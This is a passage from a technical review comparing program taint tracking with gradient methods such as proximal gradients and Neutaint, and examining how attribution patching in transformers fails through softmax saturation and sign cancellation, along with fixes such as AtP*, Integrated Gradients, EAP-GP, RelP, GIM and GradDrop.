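Both answers are correct. If the method always used steps of 1, it would sample 11, 12 and 13 in the second program, get remainders of 3, 0 and 1, and wrongly report an influence. But 4x can never be 11 or 13. With steps of 4, the method tries only values that a change in x could produce. For the same reason, it handles the earlier example of doubling x and taking AND 1, which a tracker with one label per byte gets wrong.

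A yes-or-no derivative would lose this advantage. It would record that x influences both 2x and 4x, but not that increasing x by 1 increases 2x by 2 and 4x by 4.

A conference poster by Ryan, Shah and colleagues (2019) gives another example, in which a loop shifts a four-byte number eight bits to the left each time it runs. Each shift multiplies the number by 256, until all the original bits have been shifted out. The gradients of the six outputs are 1, 256, 2¹⁶, 2²⁴, 0 and 0, whereas taint tracking labels all six. A tracker with one label per bit would correctly leave the last two unlabeled, because the labels would be shifted out with the bits. But it wouldn't show how much more the fourth output changes than the first when the input changes.

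Sampling nearby values can also miss an influence. For a byte x, x AND 128 depends only on the highest bit. At x = 60, the nearest value that changes the result is more than 60 steps away in either direction, so a few nearby samples give a derivative of zero. Flipping the highest bit or setting the byte to 255 changes the result.

### Precision and recall on seven programs

Ryan and colleagues compared their method with existing trackers on seven programs, including djpeg, which decompresses JPEG images, and objdump and strip, which process compiled programs. The trackers included libdft and DataFlowSanitizer (DFSan), a Clang compiler tool that adds tracking code when a program is compiled.

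Each reported flow paired one input byte with one branch condition. Ryan and colleagues used the ten-changes-per-byte test from the first section to decide which flows were real. That test excludes implicit flows.

The gradient method had a higher F1 than taint tracking, by 20 percentage points on average and by 33 on djpeg, where the gain was largest. In the next table, the F1 scores and the last three rows are calculated from the published precision and recall.

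| djpeg | DFSan | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| F1 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Found, per 100 real flows | 100 | 83 |
| Missed, per 100 real flows | 0 | 17 |
| False reports, per 100 real flows | about 355 | about 55 |

The gradient method produces about 300 fewer false reports than DFSan for every 100 real flows, but it misses 17 flows that DFSan finds. Its recall was lower than DFSan's on all seven programs, so the gain in F1 always came with more missed flows.

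Whether this is a good trade depends on the cost of a miss. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a more general score treats recall as $\beta$ times as important as precision:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

On djpeg, the gradient method scores higher until $\beta$ reaches about 3.7. An analyst who has to inspect every report would probably prefer the gradient method, but someone building an attack detector might not, because an attacker needs only one missed flow.

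Ryan and colleagues' test for real flows may also favour gradients. If the ten changes fail to reveal a real flow, a correct report of it counts as a false positive. DFSan reports more flows, so more of its correct reports could be miscounted this way. These errors probably don't explain most of the difference, however, since ten changes were usually enough to expose a real flow.

A more important limit is that both trackers, DFSan and libdft, follow whole bytes. Yan and Yin's bit-level rules remove many false labels without missing influences, so a tracker that used them might have come closer to the gradient method's precision. The results show that gradients were more precise than two widely used byte-level trackers, but not that they are more precise than any yes-or-no label could be.

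DFSan has also changed since the precision of 0.22 was measured. *Last Year in DFSan* (Browne, 2021) lists fixes for false positives among the improvements made between September 2020 and September 2021, after Ryan and colleagues first published their DFSan scores.

### An error in the scores for libdft

Two preprint versions of the paper appear to contain an arithmetic error. On four of the seven programs, the F1 printed for libdft is about half what its printed precision and recall imply, most likely because someone left out the factor of 2 in the F1 formula.

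With the correct F1 formula, libdft scores higher than DFSan on objdump and strip, although DFSan is ranked higher in the paper's text. The gradient method still has the highest F1 on both programs.

### Vulnerabilities and new bugs

Ryan and colleagues also tested whether each method could trace attacker-controlled input to the place where it does harm, using 21 known vulnerabilities. The gradient method succeeded on 19 and DFSan on 17. DFSan failed on the other two because it ran out of labels. The label limit is a drawback of that version of DFSan, but a tracker with more labels might have matched the gradient method, so the result isn't evidence that gradients trace attacks more accurately.

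Ryan and colleagues then used the method to find 22 new bugs, 20 of which the programs' developers confirmed. They also found two side-channel leaks, in which a program reveals secret data indirectly, for example through its running time. The size of a gradient helps with this kind of search because it indicates which bytes a value is most sensitive to, which a taint label can't do. Ryan and colleagues report that the method adds less than 5% to the overhead of taint tracking on average.

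### Gradients from a network that imitates the program

*Neutaint* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2019) trains a small neural network to imitate the program, then takes the network's gradients instead of differentiating the program itself.

1. A fuzzer generates about 2,000 inputs for a program.
2. The program runs on each input while added code records the sinks, which in the main tests are branch conditions. Each sink is recorded as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.
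3. A network with one hidden layer of 4,096 ReLU neurons learns to predict all the sinks from the input bytes.
4. A backward pass gives the slope of every predicted sink with respect to every byte.

The score for byte $j$ adds up the absolute slopes over all the sinks:

$$S_j = \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j} \right|.$$

Here $f_i$ is the network's prediction for sink $i$. The absolute values prevent a byte's effects on different branches from cancelling.

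Neutaint's network learns only from inputs and outcomes, so it can pick up influences that pass through branches or library functions. In the XML parser TinyXML, for example, a variable receives a fixed value whenever the program encounters a slash. Ordinary taint trackers miss this implicit flow, but Neutaint can learn it.

The gradients describe the model that imitates the program, so they can be wrong about the program itself. For readelf, a program that inspects compiled files, She and colleagues replaced the neural network with a logistic regression model trained on the same data. Accuracy fell from 81% to 38.6%, even though the program's actual flows were the same.

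That accuracy figure measures how well a method finds *hot bytes*, the bytes with the most influence on a program's branches. She and colleagues assumed that most hot bytes are in the structural parts of a file, such as its header, and counted how many of the highest-scoring 5% of bytes were in those parts. For the taint trackers, they ranked bytes by how often each one's label reached a sink across all inputs.

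| Program | Neutaint | libdft | DFSan |
|---|---|---|---|
| readelf | 81% | 74% | 49% |
| harfbuzz | 86% | 86% | did not run |
| mupdf | 80% | 48% | 57% |
| libxml | 65% | 56% | did not run |
| zlib | 66% | 26% | did not run |
| libjpeg | 29% | did not finish | did not run |

Dongdong She and colleagues report an average accuracy of 68% for Neutaint and 58% for libdft. Neutaint's average includes libjpeg, its worst program, but libdft's does not. On the five programs that both tools completed, Neutaint averages about 76% against libdft's 58%, so the published averages understate its lead.

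Neutaint was also much faster than libdft. On average it took about 4 minutes per program with a graphics processor, or 15 without one, while libdft took 161 minutes. Running libjpeg once normally takes 0.015 seconds, but with libdft it took more than three minutes.

A fuzzing test gives some support that doesn't depend on the assumption about file headers. She et al. gave each method's hot bytes to the same simple fuzzer and ran it for 24 hours. The fuzzer reached 61% more edges (jumps between blocks of code) with Neutaint's bytes than with libdft's. This shows that changing the chosen bytes was useful, but not that each byte influences a particular branch.

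Training a network to imitate the program may not be worthwhile for small inputs. In a separate test on five known vulnerabilities, She and colleagues generated about 2,000 altered runs per program to train each network. One input was only 298 bytes long, so they could have used the same number of runs to change every byte six times and observe the sink directly. The method is more attractive for files of several thousand bytes, where changing each byte ten times would take tens of thousands of runs.

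### Why the two studies disagree about Neutaint

Neutaint ranked first in its own study but not in the one by Ryan and colleagues. The two studies measured different things. Rivalry is unlikely to explain the different rankings, because She, Shah and Suman Jana worked on both studies.

She et al. gave credit for choosing bytes in the right part of the file, even if those bytes affected no branch. They would count a byte in the body of an image as a mistake even if it did affect a branch. Ryan et al. changed the bytes and checked individual byte-branch pairs, so they would count the first choice as a mistake and the second as correct. A method that finds the important region of a file can therefore do well on the first test and poorly on the second.

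The 5% cut-off also fixes the number of bytes each method reports. When a tracker labels nearly everything, its labels have to be turned into a ranking before they can be scored, and yes-or-no labels contain little information about rank. Neutaint's gradients rank the bytes directly.

Ryan and colleagues also excluded implicit flows, which are one of Neutaint's main strengths. She and colleagues included them when they counted the share of real flows that each method found on four programs:

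| Program | Neutaint | Triton | libdft | DFSan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyELF | 98% | 93% | 37% | 26% |
| TinyJPG | 100% | 100% | 67% | 90% |
| TinyXML | 98% | 45% | 89% | 86% |
| Zlib | 99% | 74% | 90% | 72% |

DFSan's average here is 69%, although its recall on djpeg was 1.00. Branches and calls to library functions explain some of the difference. libdft did badly on TinyELF because it had no rule for a floating-point instruction that most of the program's functions use to pass data.

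Neutaint's average of 98.7% measures only recall. She and colleagues counted every sink that an input reached as a real flow, so a method that always reported an influence would have scored 100%. They also trained the networks on inputs that reached all 50 of the chosen sinks in each program. The networks detected fewer flows when trained on inputs that reached fewer sinks.

### From programs to transformers

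Jana has since worked on information flow in language models, and wrote *GIF: Locally Sound Geometric Information Flow Control for LLMs* (2026) with Adam Storek, Nikolaus Holzer and Zhuo Zhang. Xu and colleagues cite both GIF and Neutaint.

The study by Ryan and colleagues doesn't directly test how labels and gradients compare on a transformer. In the programs, many labelled bytes had no effect on a given branch, so the gradient method could improve a lot on taint tracking by removing false labels. In a transformer, almost every label is correct if the test is whether any influence exists, and the difficulty is finding which influences are large. Ryan and colleagues also calculated precision and recall from whether a method reports a flow, so these scores don't measure whether a larger gradient means a larger effect, which attribution patching needs.

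The two gradient methods also differ in step size. Proximal gradient analysis evaluates each operation at values some distance from the current one, whereas attribution patching uses the slope at a single point. Most operations in a transformer have ordinary derivatives, so researchers don't need proximal gradients just to get one. A larger step might still help where the slope is flat, but it would take more computation, because the right step at each operation depends on how far the source has moved that operation's input. Each source would need its own derivative carried forward through the network, instead of one backward pass covering all sources.

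The lower recall is a reason for caution, but the 17% of flows missed on djpeg can't be used to estimate how much attribution patching would miss in a language model. The djpeg figure comes from integer operations and a test that tried up to ten changes per byte, while attribution patching predicts the effect of one particular replacement.

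## Saturation: a flat gradient hides a real effect

Attribution patching can miss an important component when the gradient is close to zero on the clean prompt. This is called *saturation*. The metric is flat around the current activation, even though patching in the replacement would change the metric a lot, as with max(0, x − 5) in the first section. In a transformer, the softmax that turns attention scores into weights often causes this problem.

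### A head that chooses between two keys

Suppose an attention head looks at two positions whose keys get the scores $s_1$ and $s_2$. The weight on the first position depends only on the difference $d = s_1 - s_2$:

$$w = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

This is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Its slope is $w(1 - w)$, which is close to zero when the head puts almost all its attention on one position.

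| Score difference d | Weight w | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |

On the clean prompt, d is 8. Replacing the query with the one from the contrast prompt lowers d to −2, so the weight falls by 0.880 and the head now reads mostly from the other position. Attribution patching multiplies the change of −10 by the slope at 8, which is 0.000335, and predicts a change in weight of −0.0034, about 260 times too small. If the metric rises by 3 for each unit of weight, the patching effect is −2.64 but the estimate is −0.01, so the query could rank below thousands of components that have very little effect.

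The error depends on the direction of the patch. If we start from the contrast prompt and put in the clean query, the slope at −2 gives an estimated rise in the weight of 1.05. The true rise is 0.880, so the estimate is only 19% too large.

The example still applies to real heads, which attend to many positions. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid of its score. The other keys only shift the curve left or right.

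### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues' improved version of attribution patching, AtP\* (2024), avoids this by not linearizing the softmax at all. For a query, their *query-key fix* works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts, storing the queries from the contrast prompt and the keys and attention weights from the clean one.
2. Combine each contrast query with the clean keys and compute the resulting attention weights exactly.
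3. Multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights.

If $A$ is the list of clean weights and $A'$ the list of recomputed ones, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (A' - A) \cdot \nabla_A M.$$

In the two-key example, this gives the exact change in weight, −0.880, and an estimate of −2.64 for the change in the metric. The estimate is exact only because we assumed the metric depends linearly on the weight. In a real model, it still contains any error from later layers.

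Keys take more work because changing one alters the attention weights at every later position. With T positions, a naive calculation takes on the order of T³ operations. But when one score changes by $c$, its weight goes from $w$ to $we^c / (1 - w + we^c)$, and every other weight in the same softmax is multiplied by $1/(1 - w + we^c)$, so the whole softmax doesn't have to be recomputed. Kramár and colleagues handle keys in on the order of T² operations. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

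They treat neurons similarly, taking a neuron's activation after its nonlinear function rather than before. If a ReLU neuron's input goes from −3 to 4, the slope at −3 is zero, but the neuron's output goes from 0 to 4, and multiplying that change by the gradient with respect to that output captures the effect. Activation patching gives the same result at either point, so this choice doesn't change the effect being estimated.

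To test the query-key fix, Kramár and colleagues patched every query, key, value and head output at every token position in Pythia-12B, using the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. They plotted each component's true rank against its estimated rank. Plain attribution patching ranked many important components far too low, especially queries and keys. Replacing many of these greatly changed an attention weight, as we would expect if saturation were the cause. The fix removed most of the large underestimates. A second repair in AtP\*, which changes the backward pass to reduce cancellation, helped less in this case.

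The plots cover a single prompt pair, but the fix also helped in broader tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, including one on 120 prompt pairs about names. In these tests, Kramár and colleagues counted how many forward passes a researcher would need to find the most important components. Later researchers have tested the fix less directly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* leaves AtP\* out of its 2026 comparison because AtP\* scores components at a different level of detail.

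### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients doesn't need a special rule for the softmax. It moves the activation from its clean value $a$ to its contrast value $a'$ in small steps and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\mathrm{IG}} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \nabla_a M\!\left(a + \tfrac{j}{k}(a' - a)\right).$$

With one step, this is attribution patching. As the number of steps $k$ grows, the estimate approaches the exact patching effect, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change.

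In the two-key example, five steps from the clean end use the slopes at 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. Their average is 0.075, so the estimated change in weight is −0.75, much closer to the actual −0.880 than the attribution patching estimate. Ten steps give −0.82. Five slopes taken at the middle of each interval (7, 5, 3, 1 and −1) give −0.89, so the placement of the steps can matter as much as their number.

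The guarantee holds only if the researcher moves one component at a time, as activation patching does. Each component then needs its own set of gradient calculations, which loses most of the speed of attribution patching. EAP-IG, the version of edge attribution patching that did best overall on MIB, saves time by moving everything along the path together, but its scores can then differ from the patching effects. Suppose the metric is the product of two activations, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. Patching either one alone lowers the metric by 1. If both move together, each one's average slope is 0.5, so each gets a score of −0.5. The scores add up to the effect of replacing both, but each is half the effect of patching that activation alone.

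*When Attribution Patching Lies* found that Integrated Gradients, applied to one head at a time, was more accurate than attribution patching on all nine tasks where it was practical to run. It was not practical for models with 8 billion or more parameters.

### Paths that avoid the flat stretches

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that a straight path spends too many steps where the gradient is flat. They found that the gradient for one connection on the indirect object identification task was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path.

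If the metric doesn't change over part of the path, that part should contribute nothing, so flat stretches are not errors in themselves. But with only five steps, few may land where the metric does change. In the two-key example, three of the five slopes are below 0.02.

EAP-GP chooses its path as it goes. At each step, it asks which small change to the current activation $\gamma_j$ would bring the model's output $G(\gamma_j)$ closer to $G(a')$, the output with the contrast activation in place. It then moves in that direction:

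$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j} \lVert G(\gamma_j) - G(a') \rVert^2.$$

Dividing by the length of $g_j$ makes every step the same size, so the path keeps moving even where the gradient is tiny. This can help only when the activation has many entries and some directions are steeper than others. In the two-key example, d is a single number, so there is only one path from 8 to −2.

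The final score is the activation difference times the average gradient along the new path. Unlike in Integrated Gradients, the path isn't straight, but the score still uses the straight-line difference, so it doesn't have to approach the patching effect, however many steps there are. For example, if we averaged the slope only over the steep part of our sigmoid, from 2 to −2, and multiplied by −10, we would get −1.9, more than twice the true change. EAP-GP's scores may be good for ranking connections, but they are less suitable for estimating the size of an effect.

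Zhang and colleagues tested the ranking by keeping about 2.5% of a model's edges and replacing the rest with contrast activations. They computed faithfulness as in MIB.

| Task and model | Edge attribution patching | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | 56.9% | 62.5% | 80.1% |
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 Small | 75.9% | 84.6% | 96.1% |
| Word categories, GPT-2 Small | 45.6% | 55.6% | 67.2% |
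| Capitals and countries, GPT-2 Small | 60.5% | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| Names, GPT-2 XL | 82.3% | 81.3% | 83.0% |
| Word categories, GPT-2 XL | 86.5% | 88.7% | 93.6% |

EAP-GP leads in every row, but its lead varies widely. On the names task, the lead almost disappears in the larger model. It also disappears in GPT-2 Small when the circuit keeps only 1.3% of the edges, where EAP-IG scores 45.1% and EAP-GP scores 44.8%. On a sixth task, about which years can follow a given year, the paper's tables are inconsistent about which method scores higher.

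EAP-GP also had the advantage of more computing time. Zhang and colleagues gave both methods five steps, but EAP-GP needs extra passes to find its path, so it took 232.5 seconds on the names task, compared with 49.7 for EAP-IG. EAP-IG might have closed some of the gap in results if it had used the same time for more steps. With more than five steps, EAP-GP's circuits sometimes got worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to unstable gradients near the end of the path.

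### Changing the slope used in the backward pass

RelP, by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, avoids the extra steps along a path by changing the rules of the backward pass. One rule covers GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. An ordinary backward pass uses the slope of $x\,\Phi(x)$, but RelP treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant and so uses the output divided by the input.

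This helps where GELU has a turning point. At x = −0.75, the slope is almost zero, so attribution patching predicts that raising x to 1 will change the output by about 0.001. The true change is 1.01. RelP uses $\Phi(-0.75) = 0.227$ and predicts 0.40, which is still too low but no longer negligible. At x = −4, however, $\Phi(x)$ is only 0.00003, so RelP misses the effect too.

RelP holds the attention weights constant. The query in the two-key example affects the output only through those weights, so its RelP score would be exactly zero, even worse than the ordinary gradient's −0.0034. The published tests wouldn't have exposed this problem directly, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but not queries or keys. They tested eight models on 100 pairs of prompts about names, and the gains were much larger for the residual stream and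 MLP outputs than for attention outputs.

RelP's high correlation for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large is therefore strong evidence that it works well for that kind of component. We can't tell from this result how much of the improvement comes from repairing saturation, since RelP also changes the rules for normalization and other operations.

A second test used sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M to find circuits for subject-verb agreement. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients with ten steps, and took a fraction of the computation. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance.

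### When the softmax moves the weight elsewhere

An attention score can have a zero gradient even when the head's attention isn't concentrated on one position. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions. The attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. If the first score is removed, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

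The gradient shows why neither score gets credit. Let $g_j$ be the slope of the metric with respect to the weight $A_j$. The slope with respect to the score $s_j$ is then

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = A_j \left( g_j - \sum_k A_k g_k \right).$$

The sum is the attention-weighted average of the slopes. If every position with substantial weight has the same $g$, that average equals $g_j$ and the bracket is zero. Every query and key that helped produce these scores then gets too little credit along this route.

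By the intervention test, however, the zero is correct, because changing one score leaves the output unchanged, as with y = a OR b in the first section. The query-key fix also gives zero here. AtP\*'s formulas recompute the full set of weights, including the softmax's normalization, although Edin and colleagues write that AtP\* ignores the normalization.

Edin and colleagues argue that both scores deserve credit anyway. They use Judea Pearl's example of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Either shot would have been fatal, so removing one would not change the outcome, but we still hold both soldiers responsible. They would not give credit to a component that starts contributing only after another has been removed. This is a reasonable account of responsibility, but accepting it means no longer using the patching effect as the standard.

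GIM leaves the forward pass alone and makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which means dividing the scores by a number above 1 so that the weights become more even. Edin and colleagues used 2.
- It treats the normalization factor as a constant, as RelP does.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities, such as a query and a key.

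Suppose the three weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and $g$ is 1, 1 and 0. The formula then gives a slope of 0.005 for the first score. Raising the temperature to 2 changes the weights to 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the slope rises to 0.031 because the third position, the only one with a different $g$, now has more weight. The higher temperature also helps with ordinary saturation. In the two-key example, it lowers the weight from 0.9997 to 0.982, and the estimate grows in size from −0.0034 to at most −0.18, which is still only a fifth of the true change.

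Edin and colleagues first checked whether real heads have this kind of redundancy. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, they found heads for which several positions mattered and removed the two largest scores, first separately and then together. Removing both together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. They measured the effects at the head's output so that later components couldn't compensate.

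They then tested GIM on seven models and six datasets by scoring the words of the prompt. One measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the model's output falls as the highest-scoring words are removed in turn, so higher is better. On FEVER with LLaMA-3.2 1B, GIM reached 0.62, compared with 0.39 for gradient times input and 0.28 for Integrated Gradients. AttnLRP, an earlier method that also changes the backward rules, reached 0.60. On FEVER with Qwen-2.5 1.5B, AttnLRP scored 0.61 and GIM 0.51. GIM scored highest in most combinations of model and dataset, but often by a small margin over AttnLRP.

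Edin and colleagues compared GIM with attribution patching, the query-key fix and Integrated Gradients on internal components, one layer at a time. GIM was clearly better in early layers, and Integrated Gradients was slightly better in middle and late ones.

These tests remove many words or components together, which suits a method that gives credit to backups, because the output falls once both copies are gone. GIM is poor at predicting the effect of patching a single head, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* found it less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Its scores may therefore suit a researcher looking for a set of components to remove together, but not one who wants to predict the effect of a single patch.

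It's also unclear how much of GIM's success comes from its change to the softmax temperature. The other two changes already improved the word scores substantially. Adding the temperature change improved the scores further for most models but sometimes made them worse for Qwen-2.5 1.5B. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show the temperature change works by countering redundancy, since it also alters the gradients in other ways.

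### Comparison with under-tainting

A taint tracker would detect the query's influence in the two-key example. The score goes through exponentials, a sum and a division, and the usual rule for arithmetic propagates labels regardless of the slope, so the query's label reaches the attention weight at d = 8 just as it does at d = 0. The tracker would also label both redundant scores in the GIM example, but it would label every other score in the same softmax too, including those that barely matter.

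RelP's treatment of attention is closer to under-tainting, like a taint policy with no rule for addresses. Attention weights determine which position a head reads from, much as an address determines which entry a program loads. RelP traces what the head reads but not what determined the position.

A missing rule causes the same miss on every run, so an engineer can find it by reading the policy, as Yan and Yin did with libdft. But saturation depends on the activations, so a query that gives d = 8 on one prompt might give d = 1 on another, where the slope is nearly 600 times larger. A researcher can't find saturation by inspecting the model's architecture, but may catch a component that a single prompt pair would hide by averaging the absolute estimates over many pairs.

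## Sign cancellation: opposite effects hide each other

Attribution patching can also give an important component a low score when none of the slopes is flat, because the score is a sum of positive and negative terms that can cancel. Sometimes a score near zero is correct, because the component influences the metric in two opposite ways and patching it changes almost nothing. Sometimes the two influences only nearly cancel, and a small error in estimating one of them removes the remaining effect from the score. Scores can also cancel when a researcher averages signed scores across prompts, if the component raises the metric on some prompts and lowers it on others.

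### Direct and indirect effects

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) explains opposing influences with a diagram in which A affects B both directly and through C. The total effect of changing A on B is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

In a transformer, a component has a direct effect if what it adds to the residual stream stays there until the model computes the logits. It has an indirect effect if a later layer reads what it added and responds. To measure the direct effect, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) swaps the component's output in the residual stream just before the final normalization, where no later layer can respond to the change. Subtracting the direct effect from the total gives the indirect effect.

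Only components at the last token position can affect the next-token prediction directly, because everything else needs an attention head to carry its influence there. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that effects on the logits add up, apart from the rescaling in the final normalization. Two large contributions with opposite signs can therefore leave the logits almost unchanged.

### How a 5% error hides a component

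Suppose that patching a component has a direct effect of +1.00 on the metric and an indirect effect of −0.95. The patching effect is 0.05. Attribution patching usually estimates the direct effect well, because little happens between the component and the output, but the indirect effect passes through more nonlinear steps. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large, it is −0.9975, and the total is

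$$1.00 - 0.9975 = 0.0025,$$

which is twenty times too small. A component with a direct effect of 0.05 and no indirect effect would get almost the right score even with a 5% error.

The relative error in the total is the relative error in the indirect term multiplied by the ratio of the indirect effect to the total. Here that ratio is 19, so a 5% error in the indirect term becomes a 95% error in the total. If the indirect estimate were 5% too small instead, the total would be 0.0975, almost twice the true value. A researcher would discover that overestimate by patching the component, but may never patch a component whose total effect was underestimated.

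### GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues included a repair for near-cancellation in AtP\*, alongside the query-key fix. They call it GradDrop. It works as follows:

1. Choose one layer and set the gradient through its output to zero during the backward pass. Influence can still flow past the layer along the residual stream, but not through it.
2. Compute the attribution-patching estimate for every component with this altered gradient.
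3. Repeat for every layer in the model.
4. For each component, add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one.

If $L$ is the number of layers and $\nabla_a M^{(\ell)}$ is the gradient with layer $\ell$ blocked, the score for one prompt pair is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|(a'-a)\cdot\nabla_a M^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. With this divisor, a component that has only a direct effect keeps its original score.

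Suppose our example comes from a 12-layer model and the indirect path runs through one later layer.

| Layer blocked | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The component's own layer | 0 |
| The layer on the indirect path | 1.00 |
| Each of the other ten layers | 0.0025 |

The estimates add up to 1.025, and dividing by 11 gives a score of about 0.093. This is nearly twice the true effect, but it is 37 times the original estimate, so the component is much more likely to reach the list that the researcher checks.

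The score is useful for ranking but not as an estimate of the effect. If the direct and indirect effects were exactly +1.00 and −1.00, the component would have no patching effect, but its GradDrop score would be 1/11, or 0.091. GradDrop therefore can't distinguish near-cancellation from exact cancellation, so the researcher has to patch the component to tell which it is. The score also shrinks as models get deeper. In a 36-layer model, the same component would score 0.031.

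GradDrop doesn't help if both opposing paths run through the same layer. Suppose two heads in one later layer carry estimated effects of +1.00 and −0.9975, and the component has no direct effect. Blocking that layer removes both paths, and blocking any other layer removes neither, so the score stays at about 0.002.

Kramár and colleagues describe a path by the set of later layers it passes through. Scoring every path separately would reveal all cancellation between paths, but the number of paths doubles with each extra layer. A component in the first layer of a 12-layer model has 11 later layers and so 2,048 paths. GradDrop needs only one extra backward pass per layer.

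Kramár and colleagues also use the paths to check that GradDrop won't create many new errors. If a component's effect depends on only $k$ later layers, blocking any of the others leaves its estimate unchanged, so its score is at least $(L-k-1)/(L-1)$ of the original. For $L = 12$ and $k = 1$, that is 10/11. The guarantee weakens as $k$ grows. A score can rise far above the original estimate only if the paths cancel a lot. They consider a rise of more than about three times unlikely for most components.

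### Evidence and cost

The main evidence comes from neurons in Pythia-12B on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. A few neurons with large patching effects had very low attribution-patching scores, and GradDrop moved the worst of them much higher in the ranking. To test whether cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. In our example, this ratio is 20.

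For two of the three highlighted neurons, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effects. The median ratio among all neurons with a direct effect was 0.77. If the total and direct effects had the same sign, later layers cancelled about 81% of the first neuron's direct effect and 92% of the second's. Errors of about 23% and 9% in the indirect terms would then have been enough to reduce the estimated total effects to zero. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

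The ratios show that two of the neurons had strong opposing effects, as the explanation requires. They don't show how large the errors in the indirect terms were, and three neurons on one prompt pair are too small a sample to estimate how common the problem is.

GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer, or a little over half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. Pythia-12B has 36 layers, so it needs 36 or 18.5 backward passes, which take roughly as much compute as 72 or 37 forward passes. That is little compute for someone who plans to check thousands of neurons, but more than patching the top ten would take. Kramár and colleagues found that this initial compute made AtP\* look worse than the query-key fix alone on a summary measure that gives similar weight to short and long searches.

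*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) later found almost no benefit from GradDrop. Zhang and colleagues ranked the neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, patched those with the highest scores and kept the plain estimates for the rest. The query-key fix doesn't apply to neurons, so the AtP\* ranking differs from the plain one only through GradDrop. The table gives the remaining error as a share of the total effect, averaged over 30 groups of prompts per task.

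| Task | Plain ranking | Ranking with GradDrop |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1.292% | 1.286% |
| Facts | 1.725% | 1.721% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.909% | 0.898% |

GradDrop also increased the running time from 1.3–2.6 seconds per layer to 2.6–3.5 seconds. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhang and colleagues matched the plain ranking's running time to their own method's, not AtP\*'s.

This error measure covers all 14,336 neurons in a layer, so correcting the scores of two or three would hardly change it unless their effects were very large. In their main experiment on the same model and tasks, Zhang and colleagues also found that checking the neurons with the highest plain scores identified nearly all of the ten most important ones, so GradDrop probably had few large misses to correct. The result suggests that GradDrop is unnecessary for reducing average error, but it doesn't show whether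 GradDrop corrects the rare, severe misses it is meant for.

### Averaging over prompts

Suppose a head raises the metric by 0.50 on one prompt pair and lowers it by 0.40 on another. The average effect is 0.05. If the estimates are +0.46 and −0.45, their average is only 0.005, although neither estimate is far wrong. Averaging the absolute values of the estimates, as Kramár and colleagues do, gives 0.455.

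Kramár and colleagues measured how much the true effects cancel across 120 prompt pairs about names, using

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_p \Delta_p\right|}{\sum_p |\Delta_p|},$$

where $\Delta_p$ is the patching effect on pair $p$. The result is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For the head in our example, it is 0.89. They report that cancellation across prompts is frequent, but they didn't measure how many components a signed average would have missed.

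Their formal definition of a component's true importance nevertheless averages the signed effects before taking the absolute value, so a head with effects of +0.40 and −0.40 has zero importance, although its average absolute score is 0.40. This definition is reasonable for judging whether a component helps or harms the task overall, but misleading for judging whether the model uses it, since the head strongly affects both answers.

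Averaging absolute estimates also reduces the damage from near-cancellation within a prompt. Suppose that on a second prompt pair the earlier component has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.60. With the same 5% error, its estimate on that pair is 0.37. Its average over the two pairs is then about 0.19, close to the true average of 0.225, so it no longer looks unimportant, even without GradDrop.

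Kramár and colleagues found that near-cancellation varies from one prompt pair to another, so GradDrop helps less when there are many pairs. They recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the query-key fix for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

### Union and signed sum

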